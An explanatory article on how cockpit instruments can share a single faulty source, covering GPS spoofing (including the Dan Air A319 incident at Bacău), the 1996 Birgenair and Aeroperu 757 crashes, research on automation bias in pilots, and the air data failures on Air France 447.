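The receivers also set the aircraft's clock, which timestamps the text messages between pilots and controllers. If a message carries the wrong time, the ground system that receives it may end the connection. The aircraft also broadcasts its position to controllers and other aircraft. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry's association, explains that this position comes only from the satellite receivers. A controller whose screen relies on these broadcasts therefore sees the same false position as the pilots. Controllers' altitude readings likewise come from the aircraft.

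The terrain warning that looks ahead on a stored map takes its position straight from the satellite receivers, bypassing the flight management system.

A pilot who checked all of these could count half a dozen agreeing indications and have only one source.

| Indication | Where it comes from | Sound during spoofing? |
|---|---|---|
| Second satellite receiver | The same counterfeit signals | No |
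| Other pilot's map | Flight management system | No |
| Look-ahead terrain warning | Satellite position and stored map | No |
| Controller's screen fed by aircraft broadcasts | Satellite position | No |
| Controller's radar | Radio signals timed from the ground | Usually |
| Radio beacons | Ground transmitters | Yes |
| Uncorrected inertial position | Gyroscopes and accelerometers | Yes, but it drifts |
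| Radio altimeter | Echo from the ground below | Yes, for height only |

Radar is usually independent of satellite signals, but some radars set their clocks by them. In August 2024, at a control centre beside a conflict zone, every target on one sector's screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared. Engineers found that interference with satellite signals had affected three of the centre's five radars.

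The flight management system normally tunes beacons automatically, but CANSO warns that this can fail during interference, so pilots may have to tune them by hand.

### How the inertial position goes wrong

Because an inertial position drifts, by up to two miles an hour on the DC-10's units, many newer aircraft compute a hybrid position, in which software keeps pulling the inertial position towards the satellite one. In simplified form, each update works like this:

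new correction = old correction + k × (satellite position − hybrid position)

Here k is a small fraction, and the hybrid position is the inertial position plus the correction. If k were 2% and counterfeit signals shifted the satellite position by ten miles, the hybrid position would move about five miles after 35 updates. A pilot comparing the hybrid and satellite positions would see the gap closing, as if two independent sources were coming into agreement.

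Real software is more elaborate and rejects a sudden large jump, though it may accept a slow drift. It also estimates how fast the inertial unit is drifting, so spoofing can leave it with a false drift rate that keeps moving the position after the false signals stop. Switching off the satellite input prevents further damage but may not undo the correction already made. Crews need to protect the inertial position before they enter the affected area, or have an uncorrected one to return to.

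### Flight DN402 to Bacău

On the night of 1–2 December 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 flew from London Luton to Bacău, in eastern Romania. Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* (2026) gives a timeline from the airline's internal inquiry, in universal time:

- At 23:32, the first signs of poor GPS reception appeared while the aircraft was cruising over central Romania.
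- At 23:45, during the descent, controllers told the crew that radar placed the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles from the position on its instruments.
- At 23:55, near the airport, the terrain warning sounded. The crew abandoned the approach and climbed to 11,000 feet.
- At 00:20, after controllers had guided it back by radar, the aircraft landed safely.

*Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) of what the Romanian authorities reported, mentions several onboard messages warning the crew that both GPS receivers had failed. Yet the navigation system showed "HIGH ACCURACY" when the aircraft was about four miles to the right of the localizer, the radio beam that leads to the runway. That label is the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, and it is based on the same data as the position, so it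 could not confirm the position independently.

The 3.5-mile error fits a false position better than a simple loss of GPS, if the trouble began when its first signs appeared. A system that lost GPS at 23:32 with an accurate position, then drifted at two miles an hour, would have been less than half a mile off by 23:45. Dan Air blamed spoofing and found no permanent technical fault, but the airline has an interest in that conclusion. Romania's investigators opened their own inquiry. Neither account establishes whether the terrain warning came from real high ground or from the false position.

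The controllers gave the crew independent evidence ten minutes before the warning. The localizer was also independent, since its signal comes from a transmitter at the airport, but a needle fully deflected to one side looks normal to a crew that has not yet reached the beam. Dan Air said the instruments kept showing seemingly valid data, which delayed the crew's recognition of the problem. The airline also cited fatigue, workload and bad weather on earlier flights that night.

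### Scale

*Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, reports an average of 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. It also reports a total of 41,000 between 15 July and 15 August, or about 1,300 a day. The Wall Street Journal (2024) cited Swiss analysts who counted a few dozen a day in February and more than 1,100 in August. The two sets of figures differ widely for the start of the year, but both show a sharp rise by August.

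OBOZ.UA's *Цифровая ловушка*, which summarises a Telegraph article, counts 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Single-day counts are a rough guide to the trend because military activity varies from day to day.

CANSO published a more detailed count for one control region next to a conflict zone. In 2024 its controllers filed 2,653 reports of interference and classed 799 of them as spoofing. In 513 cases the crew could not navigate without radar guidance. Fifty aircraft departed from their clearances, nine of them by climbing without permission, and 32 reports involved a terrain warning. One aircraft was cleared to turn left after take-off and fly out over water, but it turned right towards high ground and oncoming traffic before a controller intervened. CANSO thinks the true totals are higher because reporting rules are unclear.

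### Terrain warnings and trust

The look-ahead warning might have given the Cali crew more time, but it relies on an accurate aircraft position. Spoofing can make it sound an alarm over flat land or stay silent before a mountain. The older, downward-looking warning still works because it uses the radio altimeter.

False alarms also create danger. In June 2024, in the region that CANSO described, an aircraft at 37,000 feet climbed in response to a false terrain alarm while another approached from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. The first aircraft reached 37,400 feet, which left 600 feet between them instead of the required 1,000. The collision warning system is a weaker safeguard during a terrain alarm, because terrain alarms take priority over traffic alerts.

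Repeated false alarms also make it reasonable to doubt the next one. If, for illustration, one flight in a million is really about to hit high ground, and one in 1,000 in an affected region gets a false warning, only about one warning in 1,000 is genuine. A crew that ignored every warning would almost always be right, but would fly into a mountain when the warning was genuine.

TRT World's *False GPS signal surge near conflict zones complicates flight operation* (early 2024) quotes a manager at a European airline who said crews must still carry out the emergency climb at the first warning. If the warning sounds again and the crew's analysis has found no danger, they turn it off. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), an anonymous airline pilot likewise described having to silence the alarms. Ron Hay, president of the pilots' federation, told Hunt that the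 warnings were "becoming normalized" and that he feared pilots would lose trust in critical systems. These accounts are anecdotal, and none includes a count of how often crews disregard a warning.

Safety officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that spoofing had not posed major safety risks, and EASA's 2026 bulletin still does not class it as an unsafe condition that calls for mandatory action. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which OPSGROUP convened, was more worried. More than 950 people contributed to its report, and their greatest safety concern was the weakened ground proximity warning, according to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024).

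A pilot can sometimes check a terrain warning against the altimeter, which does not use satellites. An aircraft at 37,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth, so the warning must be false. On an approach at 3,000 feet, the altimeter is not enough, and the pilot needs a beacon, a controller's radar or a clear view to rule out high ground.

### Advice and new equipment

EASA's July 2026 bulletin recommends that crews near affected areas compare their position with ground beacons, check satellite time against another clock and listen for other crews reporting trouble. It also recommends watching the navigation system's own accuracy estimate. That may be the weakest check, since the Bacău aircraft showed high accuracy when it was four miles off the beam. A crew that climbs because of a suspect warning should now say "GNSS PULL UP" and give its altitude so that controllers can move other traffic,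 an instruction that assumes crews will still obey the alarm.

The workgroup advises crews to take satellite data out of the flight management system, switch off the hybrid inertial mode and set the clock to run by itself before they reach a spoofed area. Removing GPS from the flight management system does not protect the terrain warning or the weather radar. If their procedures permit, crews may also inhibit the look-ahead terrain warning to prevent false alarms at cruising altitude, but they must restore it before descending. Because some faults persist after the flight, IFALPA asks pilots to note any interference in the technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground.

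Engineers are also working on the receivers. CANSO lists signal authentication, which lets a receiver test whether a signal comes from a satellite, among the measures the industry wants standardised. The European Space Agency and the German aerospace centre DLR are developing JASPER, a spoofing detector. According to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026), JASPER warns an A320's crew of suspicious signals but does not remove the interference. The warning would at least make spoofing noticeable to the crew, as jamming already is.

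Controllers can also detect a false position with data from Aireon, a company that collects aircraft broadcasts by satellite. Aireon calculates where a transmission came from by comparing when it reached several satellites. This works even if the message contains a false position, because the arrival times depend on the aircraft's true position.

There is little measured evidence that these measures work. EASA's bulletin gives no before-and-after figures for its advice, and the daily flight counts mostly track military activity. The clearest result comes from the control centre whose radars jumped in August 2024. Its engineers disconnected the radars' satellite antennas and ran the radars on internal clocks, which they synchronised by hand with another time source on the ground. They check the arrangement daily, and CANSO reports that it has worked well so far. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing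 Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that government auditors found the FAA has no continuous monitoring for such interference, which makes it difficult even to measure the problem in the United States.

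## Two Boeing 757s with blocked air data ports (1996)

A blocked pitot tube or static port can put the same false speed or height on many displays, as counterfeit satellite signals can with position. In 1996, such blockages led to the crashes of two Boeing 757s within eight months. On 6 February, Birgenair Flight 301, a Turkish charter bound for Germany, crashed off the Dominican Republic five minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 2 October, Aeroperu Flight 603 crashed off Lima after 29 minutes in the air, killing all 70 on board. Both flights took off at night and headed out over the sea.

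The 757 has three sets of speed and altitude indicators. The captain and the first officer each have their own pitot tube and air data computer. The standby set has a third tube and works from air pressure without a computer. If one pilot's readings go wrong, that pilot can switch to the other's computer.

### Birgenair 301

The aircraft had stood at Puerto Plata airport for 20 days. According to the *Final Aviation Accident Report* from JIAA, the Dominican accident board, ground staff probably left the covers off the pitot tubes, and the airline skipped a test that Boeing recommends after a long stay on the ground. Something then blocked the captain's tube, most likely mud or debris from an insect. The tube sank with the wreckage in 7,200 feet of water, so nobody could confirm the cause.

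The routine cross-check on the runway exposed the fault. The first officer called 80 knots, and three seconds later the captain said that his airspeed indicator was not working. Procedure required him to stop, and JIAA calculated that the aircraft needed 2,280 feet to do so from that speed, on a runway of about 10,100 feet. The captain instead asked the first officer to read out the speeds and continued the takeoff. About 20 seconds after leaving the ground, he said that his indicator had begun to work.

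It had not. The sealed tube still held air at the airport's pressure, about 1,013 hectopascals. On the runway the outside pressure was the same, so the difference between the two was zero, and so was the airspeed. As the aircraft climbed, the outside pressure fell and the difference grew. In a standard atmosphere, the outside pressure at 7,000 feet is 782 hectopascals:

1,013 − 782 = 231 hectopascals

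The low-speed relation between pressure and airspeed turns this into 378 knots. At such speeds, however, the air at the mouth of a pitot tube compresses noticeably, and air data computers allow for it:

airspeed = 661.5 knots × √(5 × [(1 + difference ÷ 1,013)^(2/7) − 1])

Here 661.5 knots is the speed of sound at sea level. The result is about 364 knots, whatever the aircraft's real speed. This estimate assumes a standard atmosphere and a perfectly sealed tube. The same calculation for other heights gives values close to those the flight recorder stored from the captain's computer.

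| Height (feet) | Captain's airspeed (knots) | Estimate for a sealed tube (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 121 | 113 | Captain says his indicator has begun to work |
| 3,500 | 273 | 269 | Captain asks for the autopilot |
| 5,344 | 327 | 324 | First officer reports 200 knots and falling |
| 6,688 | 352 | 357 | Overspeed warning |
| 7,040 | 349 | 365 | Crew silences the warning |
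| 7,132 | 323 | 367 | Stall warning |

JIAA labels the first two values in the second column as ground speeds, almost certainly by mistake. The first officer had already called 120 knots on the runway, and elsewhere JIAA gives 120 knots as the captain's reading at about 500 feet. The last reading is 44 knots below the estimate, perhaps because the tube leaked slightly.

The autopilot used the captain's airspeed reading. The FAA's *Birgenair Flight ALW 301, TC-GEN* explains that in the climb the engines ran at fixed thrust and the autopilot controlled speed with the nose, raising it to slow down. Because the tube was sealed, the reading depended on height alone. Every time the autopilot raised the nose to reduce the speed, the aircraft climbed and the reading rose instead of falling. The autopilot raised the nose to 15 degrees while the real speed fell.

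### The sound indicators

Another computer had already detected the problem. It compared the two pilots' airspeeds, and when they differed by 10 knots for five seconds, it displayed two low-priority messages, RUDDER RATIO and MACH/SPD TRIM. These described side effects of the disagreement on the rudder and the trim. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter sent to the FAA in May of that year, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing's manual did not tell pilots what the two messages meant when they appeared together. Boeing later added an alert that names the disagreement.

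The captain read the messages aloud at about 4,500 feet and said that something was wrong. The first officer said that his own airspeed was only 200 knots and decreasing. The captain replied that both indicators were wrong, which was understandable given the conflicting readings. Within seconds both pilots agreed that the third, the standby indicator, was correct, but nobody flew by it. Both pilots' screens also showed a ground speed of about 212 knots, which no one mentioned. The captain suggested that odd indications were normal after so long on the ground.

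When the overspeed warning sounded, the ground speed was 199 knots. The captain rightly treated the warning as unimportant and told the crew to pull its circuit breaker. But the autopilot kept using the airspeed reading that had caused the warning, and the crew soon cut the engines back almost to idle. Seconds later the stick shaker started. This device rattles the control column when the wing is close to stalling, and it relies on the angle-of-attack vanes, not the pitot tubes. It kept shaking until the recording ended 85 seconds later.

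The first officer said "nose down", and a relief captain on the flight deck twice called out the name of the attitude indicator. The crew restored thrust, but the nose stayed up for almost a minute while the aircraft fell. JIAA found that lowering the nose when the overspeed warning sounded would have allowed a complete recovery. It named the crew's failure to recognise and respond to the stall warning as the probable cause and the blocked tube as a contributing factor.

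The alternate air data switch would have removed the false speed and the false overspeed warning, according to the NTSB, but Birgenair's manual had no procedure for it. The FAA describes a 2009 flight from Accra, Ghana, in which the captain of another 757 also continued the take-off after noticing a strange airspeed on the runway, but switched to the alternate source. When the autopilot behaved erratically, the crew flew back and landed safely. Inspectors found the remains of a beetle-like insect in the left pitot system.

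### Aeroperu 603

Mechanics in Lima had repaired the aircraft after a bird strike, and a worker then polished the lower front of the fuselage. To keep polish out, he covered the static ports with masking tape, and nobody removed it. Albright, writing for other pilots in *case study aeroperu 603*, notes that the tape matched the colour around it and that the ports are about 15 feet above the ground. The captain missed the tape during his preflight inspection.

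In a second letter that November, *Safety Recommendation* (1996), the NTSB reported tape on the three left-hand ports in the recovered wreckage. SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the Peruvian investigation, says all the static ports were taped over. Either way, both pilots' altimeters and airspeed indicators and the standby set gave wrong readings at the same time. The NTSB thought the blockage was partial, so the trapped pressure slowly followed the pressure outside. The instruments then read too low in a climb and too high in a descent.

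On the runway, the trapped pressure equalled the outside pressure, so the check at 80 knots revealed no fault. Seconds after lift-off, the first officer said that all the altimeters were stuck. They soon began to move, which made them harder to judge. According to Fear of Landing's *“It must be fictitious!” Aeroperu 603*, a frozen altimeter is easier to ignore than one that seems to respond.

Six minutes into the flight, the first officer tried the alternate air data source, which would have helped the Birgenair captain, but here that source also relied on blocked ports. Later, with the engines at idle, he observed that all three airspeed indicators agreed, but they agreed because the same tape had distorted all three.

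The false height and false speed also came from the same error. At the final impact, the captain's instruments showed about 9,500 feet and 450 knots, so the static system was holding the pressure for that height, about 710 hectopascals, while the pitot tube was measuring air at sea level. By the formula above, an aircraft flying at about 200 knots with that pressure trapped in its static system would show 450 knots, and even a parked one would show more than 400. These are estimates for a standard atmosphere, but they explain why the reading did not fall when the captain closed the throttles and extended the speedbrakes.

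### The controller's altitude

The first officer asked the controller to confirm that the aircraft was at 4,000 feet, and the controller did. A minute later he confirmed the pilots' reading of 7,000 feet, and during the attempted return he reported 10,000 feet and then 9,700. All these figures came from the aircraft's own transponder, so his screen would have shown 9,700 feet even if the aircraft had been just above the sea.

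The same controller also had a reliable measurement, the ground speed from his radar. In a single message, he told the crew that they were at 10,000 feet with a ground speed of 220 knots, but he did not say that only the speed was independent of the aircraft's air data.

About that time the crew's indicated airspeed was 370 knots. At 10,000 feet this would be a true airspeed of roughly 420 knots, so only a headwind of about 200 knots could have explained the difference from the ground speed. The crew treated the difference as another puzzle. Earlier ground speeds of 310 and 320 knots had been easier to reconcile with the indicated airspeed, because the aircraft was higher and the error was smaller.

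### Radio altimeters and ground proximity warnings

The stall warning came first. The first officer believed it, but the captain insisted that it was "fictitious". He could see the altimeter holding at 9,500 feet with the engines idle and the speedbrakes out. This should have made him doubt the altimeter, because an aircraft with so little power and so much drag must lose either height or speed. He noticed the contradiction but could not explain it.

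About two minutes later, the ground proximity warning sounded "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The warning relied on the radio altimeter, which the tape did not affect. Peruvian investigators later tested the radio altimeters and the warning system and found both working normally. According to Fear of Landing's account of the flight recorder data, the aircraft dipped to about 1,300 feet and then climbed to 4,000, while the barometric altimeters stayed above 9,000.

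The crew had several reasons to doubt the terrain warning. A wind shear alarm had sounded in calm air soon after take-off. Warnings of overspeed and of an approaching stall were sounding together, and the pilots believed that they could not both be true. A terrain warning seemed absurd over the sea, although the system measures height above any surface, including water. The captain first turned left, and the first officer asked the controller whether they were over land. The controller said that they were over the sea at 10,000 feet. According to SKYbrary's summary, the captain judged the warnings false because they contradicted his altimeter, which the controller had corroborated several times.

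The warning then stopped. The aircraft had climbed gently without the pilots intending it, but the altimeter had hardly moved, so the end of the warning seemed to confirm that it had been false. When the warning returned in the final descent, the first officer asked for the altitude once more, and the controller gave 9,700 feet. About 40 seconds later, the left wing and engine struck the sea. The aircraft bounced a few hundred feet into the air, rolled over and crashed.

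The Peruvian investigators faulted the captain for not following the procedure for terrain warnings and not noticing the radio altimeters, and the first officer for not pressing his doubts harder. The criticism about terrain warnings is hard to dispute, since a climb over the sea would have done little harm if the warning was false. But the standard escape procedure also requires full power, and the captain believed the aircraft was already flying dangerously fast.

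Eleven minutes before the first impact, the first officer asked for another aircraft to fly alongside, which could have let the pilots check both their height and their speed. The controller found a Boeing 707 that was preparing to leave, but it needed about 15 minutes.

Aeroperu's pilots also saw the RUDDER RATIO and MACH/SPD TRIM messages repeatedly, from the first minutes of the flight. In May, the NTSB had asked the FAA to make sure 757 pilots learned what the combination meant. According to Albright, the Dominican report on Birgenair came out on 25 October, three weeks after the Aeroperu crash.

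### Three indicators, or one

Comparing the three airspeed indicators would have identified the bad one on the Birgenair flight, but on the Aeroperu flight all three agreed and were wrong.

| Source | Birgenair 301 | Aeroperu 603 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's airspeed | False | False |
| First officer's and standby airspeed | Sound | False |
| Barometric altimeters | Sound | False |
| Altitude on the controller's screen | Sound | False |
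| Ground speed | Sound | Sound |
| Stall warning | Sound | Sound |
| Radio altimeter | Sound | Sound |

The Birgenair crew had identified the standby indicator as correct, so their problem was more indecision than missing information. The Aeroperu crew had to work out which instruments did not depend on static pressure, at night and with several alarms sounding. Both crews could have flown by pitch and engine power. Late in the Aeroperu flight, the first officer said that only the attitude indicators were right. Albright recommends that pilots memorise a few combinations of pitch and thrust that keep their aircraft flying safely, which gives them time to find the fault.

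Altimeters can also mislead a crew without any blockage. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit. In its final report, published in 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the helicopter's barometric altimeters had probably read about 100 feet too low because errors that were each within permitted limits had added up. Flights with three similar helicopters had shown differences of 80 to 130 feet. The board mainly blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to the jets' approach path. It also listed as a cause the Army's failure to make pilots aware of these altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the limit. The Black Hawk also had a radio altimeter, but crews flew the route by barometric altitude.

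### Pilots and automated alerts in the simulator

Pilots can overlook accurate instruments even on a calm flight. In *Automation Bias* (1998), the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other information. They had 25 airline pilots fly alone in a simplified cockpit simulator. Sometimes the automation failed to change the altitude, heading or radio frequency and gave no alert, although the displays showed the failure. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

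The experiment also included a false engine fire message. The engine's gauges stayed normal and there were no other signs of a fire. Every pilot who saw the message shut down the engine, although the pilots also said that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not appeared.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simpler flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

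*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) compared professional pilots flying alone with two-pilot crews. The crews were just as prone to the errors, and some again remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Training about the bias and on-screen reminders to verify the automation made no measurable difference. In an earlier experiment with students, pairs also did no better than individuals, though training reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed.

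These were small studies in simplified simulators, where shutting down a healthy engine has no real consequences. Acting on a single message may also be prudent when there could be a fire on board. But that does not explain the false memories or the changes of altitude and heading that pilots missed.

The experiments resemble the Birgenair flight, where correct instruments were in view, more than the Aeroperu flight, where most of the instruments the pilots could have checked were wrong. The resemblance to Birgenair is only partial, because the captain dismissed several automated warnings. But for about a minute after he said both airspeed readings were wrong, none of the three pilots disconnected the autopilot, which was still raising the nose in response to one of those readings.

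## Air France 447 (2009)

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings became false. The Birgenair and Aeroperu crews had spent minutes working out which instruments to believe, but on Flight 447 the flight control computers detected the false airspeed in about a second, and one of the pilots said "we've lost the speeds" about 11 seconds later. The aircraft still stalled and fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the fault appeared, killing all 228 people on board.

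Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck, which lay 3,900 metres underwater. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) relies on the flight recorders and on fault messages that survived in the aircraft's computers. The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the fault. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who had about 800 hours on the A330 and the similar A340, was flying. The copilot in the left-hand seat, who had about 4,500 hours on the two types, was monitoring.

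### Ice inside the tubes

Heaters keep ice off the outside of the A330's pitot tubes, and ice crystals bounce off the metal, but some crystals enter the opening. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them, they pile up and partly block the tube, and the pressure inside falls towards static pressure. The airspeed reading then drops, whereas the sealed tube on the Birgenair 757 made the reading climb with height. Such blockages usually clear after a minute or two. All three of the A330's tubes passed through the same cloud, so the crystals were a common cause of failure.

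Certification rules at the time required probes to be tested against supercooled water, at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. From 1995, Airbus's own specification also included ice crystals. But no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might meet, and scientists did not know precisely the size and density of ice crystals at high altitude.

The BEA uses an example to show how far the error from one blocked tube can spread. An A330-200 is cruising at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind when ice causes its measured Mach number, the ratio of its speed to the speed of sound, to fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

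| Value | True | Computed from the iced tube |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | About 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The displayed altitude changes because the static ports on this model read slightly high in cruise. The computers correct for this using the Mach number, so a false Mach number produces a false correction. The two main altimeters drop by 300 to 350 feet and the third by only about 80, and the vertical speed display briefly shows a false descent. These readings give a pilot some reason to raise the nose.

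The computed wind is wrong because the computer subtracts airspeed from ground speed to get it. The inertial units still measure a ground speed of 431 knots, so a false airspeed of 182 knots gives a wind of 249 knots. Forecasts for Flight 447's route gave a wind of about ten knots, so a figure like this would have been obviously wrong. But pilots rarely need this clue when the displayed airspeed itself has dropped sharply.

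The crew could have avoided the icing by flying around the storm. Both pilots' navigation displays showed the storm using data from a single weather radar. When the more experienced copilot took the captain's seat, he found the radar's sensitivity at the "calibrated" setting and turned it up to maximum. Soon after, he suggested turning slightly left, and the aircraft changed heading by 12 degrees, two minutes before the pitot tubes iced up. Another Air France A330 reached the area 37 minutes later. Its captain saw a line of storms in green and yellow at the calibrated setting and in yellow and red at maximum, and flew 70 to 80 nautical miles around it. Nobody recovered the radar images from Flight 447, so it is unknown how alarming they looked.

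### The first minute

At 02:10:04 UTC, the airspeed reading from the captain's probes dipped for less than a second, just after the first officer's had fallen. The autopilot disconnected, and the sudden drop made the flight control computers revert to a less protected mode called alternate law. The aircraft can stall in alternate law, whereas in normal law the computers limit the angle of attack so that it cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

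A gust rolled the aircraft to the right as the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls, corrected the roll and pulled back on his sidestick. Within about ten seconds, he had raised the nose from its cruise angle of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees.

| Time | Speed on left display | Flight director bars | Stall warning | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:08–17 | False | Absent | Two bursts of a second or less | Nose rising |
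| 02:10:17–21 | False | Back, guiding to the cruising altitude | Silent | Climbing |
| 02:10:26–36 | False | Back, set to climb at 6,000 feet per minute | Silent | Passing about 37,000 feet |
| 02:10:36–47 | True, 223 knots at first | On for a second, set to climb at 1,400 | Silent | Climb slowing |
| 02:10:47–51 | True | Set to climb at 1,400 | Silent | Nose about 6 degrees up |
| 02:10:51–02:11:40 | True | Set to climb at 1,400 | Continuous | Peaks near 38,000 feet, then falls |
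| After 02:11:45 | Mostly invalid | Mostly absent | Stops, then restarts ten times | Falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |

The monitoring copilot did his job as a second pilot by noticing that the aircraft was climbing and telling his colleague several times to descend. The colleague pushed the nose down a little, but the aircraft kept climbing. By 02:10:50 the monitoring copilot was calling the captain back to the cockpit.

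### What was on the screens

The flight control computers had stopped using the three airspeeds, but the speeds stayed on the pilots' displays. On an A330, a small flag at the foot of the speed tape shows that the limit speeds are gone, but the current speed remains. The display replaces the current speed with a warning only when it drops below 30 knots. The left-hand speed fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby speed fell a few moments later.

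The recorder did not store the speed on the right-hand display, which the first officer was using to fly, so BEA reconstructed it from the fault messages. The first officer's probe had iced up by 02:10:05 and cleared for good no later than 02:10:46. But one of the pilots had switched the right-hand display to the third air data computer, and the standby probes that feed it did not clear until about 02:11:06. The switch is a normal remedy for one bad source, but it left the first officer with a false speed for some 20 seconds after his own probe had recovered.

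The alert screen was hard to use. It has seven lines, and an arrow appears when more messages are waiting. When the automation disconnects on an A330, the screen shows that the autopilot and autothrust are off and that the thrust is locked, and a chime repeats every five seconds until a pilot takes control of the thrust. These messages, like RUDDER RATIO on the 757s, describe effects of the faulty airspeed readings. While the aircraft climbed, the monitoring copilot read out the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law in what the BEA calls a disorganised manner.

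A thawing tube also caused a false speed prediction. An arrow on the speed tape predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes in the reading. When the ice cleared and the reading jumped back up to the true value, the calculation treated the jump as acceleration. For several seconds around the start of the continuous stall warning, the arrow probably showed the aircraft speeding up.

### Bars that returned by themselves

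The A330's flight director needs at least two valid air data sources. Without them its bars disappear, but the flight director stays switched on, and the bars return about a second after two sources agree again. Two pitot tubes with similar amounts of ice in them can meet this condition by giving similar wrong readings.

When the flight director bars come back in this way, they return in a mode that holds the heading and vertical speed of that moment. At 02:10:26 the aircraft was climbing steeply because of the copilot's stick movements, so the bars returned with a target of 6,000 feet per minute. For ten seconds, they directed him to continue the climb he had just created. He could have taken this as confirmation from the computer, although the target was based only on the aircraft's vertical speed when the bars returned.

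From 02:10:47 the flight director's target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and it did not change during 49 seconds of stall warning. An aircraft about to stall needs its nose lowered, but once this one had begun to fall, flight director bars set for a climb could only indicate more nose-up.

The recorders captured the position of the flight director bars but not where the pilot was looking, so it is unknown whether he followed them. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed avoids this risk by having the crew switch off the flight directors, but nobody did so.

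The two sets of computers also treated data from the same probes in opposite ways. The flight control computers kept the aircraft in alternate law until the end of the flight, even after all three speeds were correct. The guidance computers, which drive the flight director bars, used the speeds again each time two of them matched.

### A stall warning that depended on airspeed

On the 757s, the stall warning worked throughout because it relied on the angle-of-attack vanes. The A330 has vanes too, and ice did not disable them, but its stall warning also depends on airspeed data in two ways.

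The angle of attack that triggers the stall warning rises as the Mach number falls. At cruising speed, the warning sounds when the angle is only about 1.5 degrees above normal. BEA calculated that the warning should have sounded for longer in the first 15 seconds than it did. It probably stopped because all three Mach numbers were falsely low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, far above the real angle.

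If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat every angle of attack reading as invalid, and the stall warning stops. Designers chose this because the vanes that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to align, and a slow aircraft would otherwise set off false warnings.

By 02:11:45 the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. A pitot tube works only when it points roughly into the oncoming air, and these tubes no longer did. The measured speeds became invalid, and the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped just as the captain returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was deeply stalled.

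About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack fell, the speed readings became valid, and the stall warning started again. Anyone judging the controls by the warning would have concluded that pushing forward caused a stall and pulling back cured it. The recordings don't prove that he drew this conclusion.

The warning's logic left out other evidence that an aircraft was stalled. The last recorded values were a descent of 10,912 feet per minute, which is about 108 knots straight down, a ground speed of 107 knots, and a nose 16.2 degrees above the horizon. Leaving wind aside, the aircraft was moving down as fast as it was moving forward, on a path 45 degrees below the horizon. The angle between wing and air was therefore about

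16 + 45 = 61 degrees

and the aircraft's total speed was about 150 knots, not less than 60. The pilots had pitch, altitude and vertical speed on their displays until the end. A nose well above the horizon, high engine power and an altimeter falling by 10,000 feet a minute fit almost nothing except a stall. The pilots had no direct display of angle of attack, and the mark that shows the stall speed disappears from the tape when the flight control computers reject the speeds.

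BEA also cites laboratory research on why people miss alarms. Under a heavy workload, and when sound and sight conflict, people tend to favour what they see. Flying on instruments is mostly visual work, and the crew's displays did not show the word "stall".

### How far the bad speeds explain the crash

The ice took away the protections that would have prevented a stall, so without the ice, the same stick movements would probably not have brought the aircraft down. But the false speeds did not themselves put the aircraft into a stall. When BEA and Airbus simulated the first 50 seconds with no input from the flying pilot, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The turbulence was light and had eased by 02:10:30.

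The climb used up the speed. If thrust and drag roughly cancel, an aircraft trades speed for height according to

speed after² = speed before² − 2 × gravity × height gained

Climbing from 35,000 to 37,000 feet would slow an aircraft from a true airspeed of 461 knots to about 409 knots. In the thinner air at 37,000 feet, that would show as an airspeed of about 229 knots. The left display read 223 knots when it recovered at about that height. The loss of nearly 50 knots since the autopilot disconnected was therefore real, and the climb accounts for almost all of it.

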